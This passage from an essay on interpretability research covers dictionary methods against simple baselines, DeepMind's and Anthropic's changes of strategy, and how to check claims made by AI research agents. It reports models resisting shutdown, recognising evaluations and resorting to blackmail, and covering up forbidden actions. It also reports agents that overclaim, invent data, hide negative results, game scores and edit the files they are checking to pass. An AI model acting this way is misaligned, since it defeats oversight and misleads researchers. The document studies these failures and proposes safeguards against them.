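This is the best direct evidence for any of the explanations, but it comes from one team that was also arguing for a new strategy and so had some reason to be hard on the old one. Nanda's 2024 remark makes the account more believable because it predates the change in strategy.

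The lack of an agreed measure explains why researchers competed on reconstruction error. It explains the rows in the table less well, because a specific claim already implies a task to test it on. Once Bricken and colleagues had suggested monitoring for a chosen feature, anyone could pick a feature and test the idea. Labelled data were also available, as work by Gurnee and colleagues and by OpenAI's team shows.

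A related defense is that researchers should have some time to explore a young method before anyone asks whether it beats the alternatives. That seems right for the period up to autumn 2023, when researchers were still finding out whether the method worked on language models. It is harder to apply to 2024. DeepMind's team now aims to explore freely for two weeks before looking for an objective test, and the six months it describes are about thirteen times as long. However, the team set the two-week rule with hindsight, and it accepts longer periods for work such as new model architectures, where each experiment takes longer.

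### Beliefs about neurons, and the pull of available tools

Cammarata, by contrast, thinks the field misread its early evidence about neurons. In his account, researchers first studied neurons and circuits directly, then gave up because networks looked so tangled that only a second model could untangle them.

The image model InceptionV1 was a standard example of a network with almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After later architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are reportedly easy to interpret.

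The belief that neurons were hopeless would explain why researchers were slow to test them as practical tools. Shone and Dunlap published their tests of untrained neurons for detection and steering in November 2026, 37 months after Bricken and colleagues' paper. But that belief doesn't explain why researchers skipped linear probes. If concepts are directions in activation space, as the superposition hypothesis holds, then a linear probe is an obvious way to look for one, so researchers who believed in superposition had more reason to try probes.

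Newcomers may also have followed the tools and mentors available to them. Gemma Scope came with a tutorial, and the MATS program paired new researchers with established ones. Nanda and colleagues admit that interpretability researchers, themselves included, are strongly biased toward "exciting" and "fancy" techniques, and that this often leads to poor decisions. Their admission is direct evidence of what researchers preferred, but not of why any particular baseline was missing.

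Mentors also helped end the delay. Nanda co-wrote both the May 2024 study in which simple averages beat dictionaries at editing names and the comparison on 113 datasets. The number of papers doesn't show how much fashion mattered, because researchers would have written many papers about either a useful tool or a merely fashionable one.

### Delays in fields without the publicity

Other parts of machine learning have had similar delays without a famous demonstration. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 neural methods for recommending products or films, all accepted by leading conferences in the previous few years. The three researchers could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of those seven. The seventh beat the simple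 methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim found something similar in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together and different ones far apart. Papers in the field often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. But the newer methods often used a stronger underlying network, and researchers often tuned them on the test set. When Musgrave and his colleagues gave every method the same network and tuned them the same way, the improvement over the years was marginal at best.

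Both fields had agreed tasks, labelled data and standard scores, and their papers went through peer review. Training also took much less compute than it did for the largest dictionaries. So a field can be slow to run fair comparisons even without the special conditions that surrounded dictionaries, though those conditions may still have contributed to the delay there.

The recommender and metric-learning papers usually included older methods but gave them too little tuning or a weaker network, whereas the dictionary papers more often left the relevant method out altogether. The label-free ideal and the focus on activations can explain these omissions, because they affected which methods researchers saw as rivals.

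D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek and colleagues had proposed a general cause in *Winner's Curse?* (2018). They argued that machine learning rewards new methods that beat earlier ones, and that rigor had not kept up with the pace of publication. Researchers therefore have little reason to tune an old method as carefully as their own. The paper collects cases in which careful retuning erased an apparent advance. Its recommendations include tuning baselines as carefully as the new method and reporting negative results. The paper supports its argument with examples but does not measure what researchers would have done under other incentives.

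Ordinary incentives of this kind and a narrow view of which methods counted as rivals probably explain most of the delay in testing dictionaries against simple baselines. The incentives explain why few people worked hard on the alternatives, and the narrow view explains why the first papers included comparisons with neurons and PCA but not with prompts or word lists. Cost accounts for a few more months of delay among outsiders, and the lack of an agreed measure explains what many researchers were working on instead. Publicity and peer review explain little of the delay.

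The delay was also fairly short compared with delays in these other fields. The recommender methods had been published roughly one to four years before the 2019 study, while the late comparisons in the table came after five to twelve months. But interpretability was a much smaller field, so each month of delay occupied a larger share of its researchers.

### DeepMind's new rules

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* came out on 1 December 2025, about nine months after DeepMind's negative results. It describes a way of choosing projects that would have led researchers to run many of the missing comparisons earlier.

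A project starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from acting differently when they are being tested. The researchers then choose a proxy task that tracks this goal and that they can measure on today's models. In this example, the task could be suppressing one test-aware behavior in a current model. A proxy task is close to a downstream task and differs from a proxy metric such as reconstruction error. The researchers check the task by asking whether success would convince them that they had moved toward the goal.

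The team's next rule, method minimalism, is to try the simplest methods first. These include prompting, steering, probes, reading the model's written reasoning, and writing the start of the model's answer to see how it continues. The team suggests spending a few days on these and developing something new only if they fail. It also considers comparison with baselines crucial when a project contributes a method, while a project that contributes an insight about a model mainly needs to make a prediction that could turn out wrong.

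The team's rules allow exploratory projects, but each should end with a test stated without interpretability concepts. A latent's examples are weak evidence that it represents awareness of being tested. It is better evidence if a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often the model resorts to blackmail. The team also warns against trusting a proxy task for too long. For instance, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would score well but miss strategic deception.

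Nanda and colleagues illustrate method minimalism with a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model sometimes disabled a shutdown script after being told that it would be shut down before it finished solving math problems. Methods that look inside a model were expensive to run on one this large, so the team read its written reasoning first. The model seemed confused about which instruction mattered more. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, and they stopped there. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so confusion about priorities doesn't explain the behavior of every model.

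The DeepMind researchers' main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on existing tests, largely because it recognized them as tests. Jack Lindsey's team took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, which raised the rate of misaligned behavior to about 8%. Dictionaries did not beat this difference vector, although the DeepMind researchers would have expected them to make such steering easier.

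One pair of prompts was enough here, unlike in most cases in Anthropic's 2024 appendix. The later success also took some searching, since several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail. Subtracting a vector could also introduce misaligned behavior rather than reveal it. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but says researchers need to check for it.

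### What the comparisons changed, and what they didn't

The comparisons that dictionaries lost, including those on unfamiliar data and unlearning, led fairly directly to the decision to work less on dictionaries. Nanda and colleagues concluded that dictionaries were good for discovering unexpected things but not useful enough to justify the field's investment. But they also mention a study in which dictionaries seemed better for detecting personal information, though not on English text alone.

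The broader move away from fully reverse-engineering models has other causes, which don't depend on whether probes outperform sparse autoencoders. Models now show behavior worth studying directly, such as scheming and gaming their rewards. They also work through long chains of reasoning and tool use that many existing techniques handle badly. Networks can compensate when researchers switch off a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it gives substantial weight to the possibility that advanced AI will arrive in two to five. It considers the promise of the new approach a stronger argument than the disappointments of the old one.

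### Objections to judging by tasks

One commenter under the post objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, with uses nobody can predict. Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work around results expected within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. It argues only that interpretability already has more curiosity-driven work than it needs, because researchers enjoy it.

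Lindsey's own practice also challenges the rules. According to Nanda and colleagues, he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. His team also had early access to new models, where almost any exploration might turn up something. Most researchers don't have that access.

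*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that the new standard will distort the field. Interpretability methods carry extra burdens that competing methods avoid, it says, so if everyone judges them against those competitors, the work that survives will be what improved the metric rather than what produced understanding. This worry is reasonable for research meant only to explain a model, but it doesn't apply to someone who offers a latent as a detector, because that person has chosen the metric.

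Leo Gao argued for the other side in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after DeepMind's post. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* responds to both. It credits the pragmatic camp with grounding research in real behavior and data but argues that each camp misses something important.

### Anthropic's priorities a year later

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team had shifted toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward new ways of describing what models do at different levels of detail.

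The update's first reasons concern changes in the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators of such incidents need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. These reasons would hold even if dictionaries had won every comparison in the table, so they are not evidence that the dictionaries' losses caused the shift.

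Practice at Anthropic has changed unevenly. Shone and Dunlap, working in the company's fellowship program, tested neurons against simple baselines. Six months earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported no comparison with a linear probe for detecting a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested.

If models write down less of their reasoning, reading what they write will become a weaker baseline, and methods that use activations will matter more. Linear probes also use activations, so there will be just as much reason to compare new methods with them.

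## Checking claims made by automated interpretability research

AI agents, language models that run code and choose their own next steps, can now do much of the work that researchers put off during the sparse autoencoder boom. They can train and tune a probe and write up a comparison without taking a week of a researcher's time. But agents also make their own claims, and recent tests show that they often overstate results and sometimes leave out baselines or repeat answers they have read.

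### What the agents do

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes an early trial of the company's own agent, Scribe. Researchers gave it a genomics model, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting latents. It picked out several, including one active on ribosomal RNA that Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported in a preprint. Scribe has also steered an image generator using the difference between the generator's activations on smiling and frowning faces.

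*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system with two loops. In the first, an agent proposes competing explanations for a unit and tests them with targeted prompts, and in the second, an agent writes sets of prompts and searches for units that distinguish between the sets. Agents have also audited models for hidden objectives and written descriptions of neurons.

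Goodfire found its agents biased toward optimism. When an agent could not get the data it needed, it might generate synthetic data with the expected trend. Agents also described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal" and accepted a perfect score that came from a bug. Goodfire observed these errors in daily use, so we can't infer from them how common such errors are.

### Agents that explain and search

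In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne tried to improve on Delphi, a standard library that shows a language model the texts on which a latent is active and asks it for a label. They had judged 19 of Delphi's first 50 labels for a Gemma 2 dictionary to be inadequate. Their agent could write its own test sentences, steer the model and revise its explanation, but this extra investigation did not raise automated explanation scores. On 27 latents, the agent averaged 81.6%, Delphi 83.8%, and human experts with similar tools 67.6%.

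The problem may lie as much in the scores as in the agent. The experts described one latent as active on parts of "so far", "thus far" and "to date". Their description scored 59% on a detection test, while Delphi's label, which mentions only "so far", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' explanations better, though by criteria they set themselves. Their agent once tried 45 rewordings of a label to gain 2%. It rarely used its steering tool, which could not raise its score.

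In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents on finding latents for 20 named concepts. For each concept, an agent writes texts with and without it, searches a dictionary of 131,072 latents and submits one for comparison with a latent chosen by experts. The best agents nearly matched the experts at separating texts with the concept from other texts (92.9 against 98.9 out of 100) but fell far short on steering (31.5 against 57.8).

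Some agents designed a good test and then misread the result. Claude Opus 5 was looking for a latent that detects Portuguese, and submitted one that activated more strongly on the English translation of a sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). On another task, the same model rejected a supposed latent for cats after using phrases such as "Copycat killer" to show that it was responding to the letters "cat".

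The benchmark compares steering with a latent to no steering and to steering with a random direction, but not to steering with a difference in means. Each agent could have computed a difference in means from the texts it had already written, and this baseline had outperformed a dictionary in *CLaS-Bench*. Tan and colleagues don't need this baseline to measure how well agents search a dictionary, but without it, even a perfect score would not show that the dictionary was worth searching.

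### Agents that already know the answer

A circuit is a set of model parts that together perform a task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 that explained the parts of circuits from six published analyses. The agent used its tools about 14 times per part. It matched the published explanations about as well as a simpler system, in which the same model read one fixed batch of results and answered once.

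Claude also knew at least one answer beforehand. Without running any experiments, it could list the parts, with their layer and head numbers, of the circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right name. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognizing the task, and its explanations mostly avoided the original paper's terms.

Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results with shuffled ones to test whether the experiments mattered. An agent that works from memory should do equally well however many shuffled results they add. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled share passed about 70%, and then fell substantially. The agent was therefore using the evidence, but the test doesn't show how much memory helped.

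The published answers were not fully reliable either. One paper had labelled an attention head, a part of the model that moves information between tokens, as attending to the previous token. In a check on 150 texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time, so an agent that correctly disagreed with the paper would have lost marks.

### Agents that run whole studies

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tests complete pieces of interpretability research by running their code. The 30 projects it covers include ten replications by agents, ten open-ended studies by agents and ten by people. The paper's own checking agent found at least one coherence fault in 80% of the projects and at least one reproducibility fault in over 90%. The standard was strict, since a project failed an item if it failed in any of three checking runs.

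Some faults were serious. One agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported a proposed circuit, although the circuit alone retained −4.2% of the model's performance on the task. Another claimed to have found an important circuit, but removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 agent runs across seven sciences. An AI judge found that agents overclaimed and hid negative results in 78.1% of the runs. In 82.5%, the agent noticed a critical flaw in its own work but reported the conclusion unchanged. The judge agreed fairly well with experts on a sample of 50. The paper's totals imply that missing baselines affected nearly half of the runs.

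Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers for *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* None reached the standard of a leading conference. The text didn't match the underlying files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's, so fabrication depends heavily on the agent. Fei and colleagues likewise found that the strongest models rarely invented results, but that overclaiming was common with all of them. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may make fewer such errors.

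### What changes when agents do the work

The labor of running a baseline is much less of an obstacle now. Zhang and colleagues spent about $9 per paper, including experiments. The word-deletion test of SHIFT would be a small part of such a project.

The field's narrow view of which methods to compare against may last longer, because research agents learn the field from its papers. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Code to research interpretability, it wrote three papers, all about sparse autoencoder features, a year after the negative results. Agents also tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when they mentioned newer ones in their papers. According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do.

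Reviewing is likely to become a bigger problem. Experts in Bai and colleagues' study took 2.2 hours on average to check a project. At that rate, checking 117 papers would take about 257 hours, or more than six working weeks, for research that cost around $1,000 to produce. Goodfire already describes human checking as the main bottleneck.

Agents can also pick their best example from far more attempts. A person might examine ten latents before writing a paper, while Claude Opus 5 tested about 80 per task in Tan and colleagues' benchmark.

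### How 200 attempts produce a winner

Suppose a linear probe detects a concept with 80% accuracy, and an agent tries 200 latents as detectors. Every latent also has a true accuracy of 80%, so none is better than the probe. On a test set of 400 examples, the measured accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of about 2 points. For simplicity, assume the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

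The agent reports the latent with the highest score. With $n$ latents and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, its average lead over the probe is

$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of it below $x$. For 200 latents the integral is about 2.75, so the winner appears to beat the probe by 5.5 points.

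| Latents tried | Average lead of the best | Chance that some latent leads by over 4 points | Lead needed to keep false alarms below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 3.3 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 37% | 5.6 |
| 80 | 4.9 | 84% | 6.5 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 99% | 7.0 |

The winning latent's expected accuracy on a fresh test set is 80%, the same as the probe's, because the luck that raised its score to 85.5% doesn't carry over. A reader who sees only the winner would take the 5.5-point gap as good evidence for the latent. Even if every latent's true accuracy were 3 points below the probe's, the best of 200 would still appear to beat the probe by 2.5 points.

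Latents tested on the same examples share some of their errors, which usually reduces the part of the best latent's lead that is due to chance. Real latents differ in quality, so choosing the best is sensible, but it is a mistake to report the score used to choose it.

### A checking procedure

The following steps would catch most of the errors above. Few of these steps are specific to interpretability, and an agent can do most of the work.

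1. Name the task and the cheapest rival before the run. Someone who picks the rival afterwards can pick one that loses. A person or agent who hasn't seen the proposed method should suggest rivals too, since nobody in Marks's group thought of word deletion. The task should be the actual use, because proxies are weak guides to it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 dictionaries and found a rank correlation of only 0.30 between explanation scores and steering. This means that, of two dictionaries, the one with the better explanation score steers better about 65% of the time. When they kept only the latents best suited to steering, the correlation disappeared.

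2. Give both methods the same labels and the same amount of tuning, and make sure the rival works. In one of Fei and colleagues' cases, an agent announced that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4% at forecasting a building's energy use. The network had barely learned anything. The agent wrote in its own review that the finding was "uninterpretable", but still opened the abstract with it.

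3. Add a null baseline that goes through the whole process. The agent can analyze a random network, random directions or shuffled results without being told. If it still reports a discovery, its reports on real data mean little. Haklay and colleagues' noise test also helps to reveal answers that come from memory.

4. Count every attempt, including abandoned latents, prompts and rewordings. Nobody can judge a lead of 5.5 points without knowing whether it came from one attempt or 200. The software that runs the experiments should keep this record, because an agent's report may leave out the failures.

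5. Test the final choice once, on data the agent has never seen. The data should include difficult negative examples and text from other sources. Several agents in Tan and colleagues' benchmark chose a latent for Portuguese that seemed promising on their own sentences but was inactive on some ordinary Portuguese in the held-out set.

6. Have a separate party replicate the result by running the code. Reading the paper isn't enough. Bai and colleagues' checking agent agreed with human experts over 80% of the time, but only about 45% when it couldn't see or couldn't run the code. The replicator should ideally use a different model, which is less likely to share the first agent's blind spots, and should not be able to change the original files. In early trials, the checking agent sometimes edited them to justify a pass.

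7. Publish the losses along with the attempts and the code. If only wins appear, readers face the same selection problem across the whole field that the 200 latents create in one study. Other agents will also waste time repeating the failures.

People still have to decide which results deserve a closer look. Bai and colleagues' agent found 67 of the 87 faults that experts found, plus 51 others. It usually checked an agent-written project in under half an hour. One of the 20 faults it missed was in a project that presented a result from a single translation task as an average over all its tasks. An automated check can therefore screen every project, while experts review the important claims and a random sample of the rest.

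### Matching the check to the claim

A strict check can still test the wrong thing. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four kinds of claim about latents and grade the evidence for each. The table's last column adds the step of the procedure that seems most important for each kind.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence | Most important step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description: the latent represents X | A label based on selected examples | Correct predictions on difficult negatives and counterexamples, and a label that doesn't fit similar latents | Unseen data |
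| Prediction: the latent detects X | A correlation in the training data | Good results on new kinds of data, with matched labels and checks for leaks | A rival with the same labels |
| Mechanism: the model uses the latent to do X | The latent is active at the right time, or an uncontrolled edit changes the output | Controlled edits, and tests of other routes through the model | A null baseline |
| Control: editing the latent produces X | A few successful examples | Wins against matched methods, with side effects and robustness measured | The cheapest rival, often a prompt |

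Agents can easily mistake evidence for one row as evidence for another. Suppose an agent finds a latent that is active on Portuguese text and makes the model write Portuguese when turned up. These findings support a description of the latent and, if it steers better than a prompt, a claim about control. They don't show that the model normally uses the latent to select which language to write.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which this last step failed. Researchers edited activations along a direction with two parts. One part varied with the concept but had no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally dormant. The edit used the signal from the first part to activate the second, which changed the answer through a route the model had not been using. A successful edit can therefore give researchers real control over the output while misleading them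 about the mechanism.

### Discovery, gaming and early tests

The procedure fits discovery claims less well, because nobody can name the task in advance. *Into the Unknown* (2026) explains that benchmarks for research agents usually rely on answers people have already found. Without such an answer, evaluators have to judge the research directly, and a paper whose experiments never ran as described can fool AI reviewers. *Into the Unknown* also cites a finding that the apparent novelty of language models' ideas largely disappears when someone carries them out.

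A partial solution is to give another search method, such as semantic search or a language model asked for hypotheses, the same time and budget, and count how many suggestions from each method pass testing. But this comparison doesn't measure how important the discoveries are, and one surprising mechanism may matter more than fifty minor ones. Once an agent has made a discovery, that discovery is also a claim about a known concept, which the table covers.

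Any fixed test can also become a target. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that every approach they tried drifted toward gaming the explanation score, and a simple script that kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and their agent. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to learn an equation's solution from data. The instructions happened to state the exact solution, so the agent submitted it without reading the data. They argue that adding another score only creates a new target, and call for checks that the agent doesn't control. Hidden and regularly replaced test sets would help, as would inspecting the code behind a good score.

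The evaluators of automated research also need to be tested. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that automation won't advance the field unless evaluation is partly automated too, but that good tools for evaluating the evaluators don't exist yet. One way to start would be to plant known faults in some projects and count how many an evaluator finds.

A method may lose to a probe because its first version is poor, so a strict rule requiring early tests could end the work before anyone improves it. The procedure should therefore apply to claims that a method is useful or that a finding is true, but not to earlier work that researchers label as exploration.

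If researchers publish their code and test, a method's early loss to a simple baseline is less final, because an agent can rerun the comparison for a few dollars when a better dictionary comes out. The agent can use new test data so that tuning to the old set gives the method no advantage.
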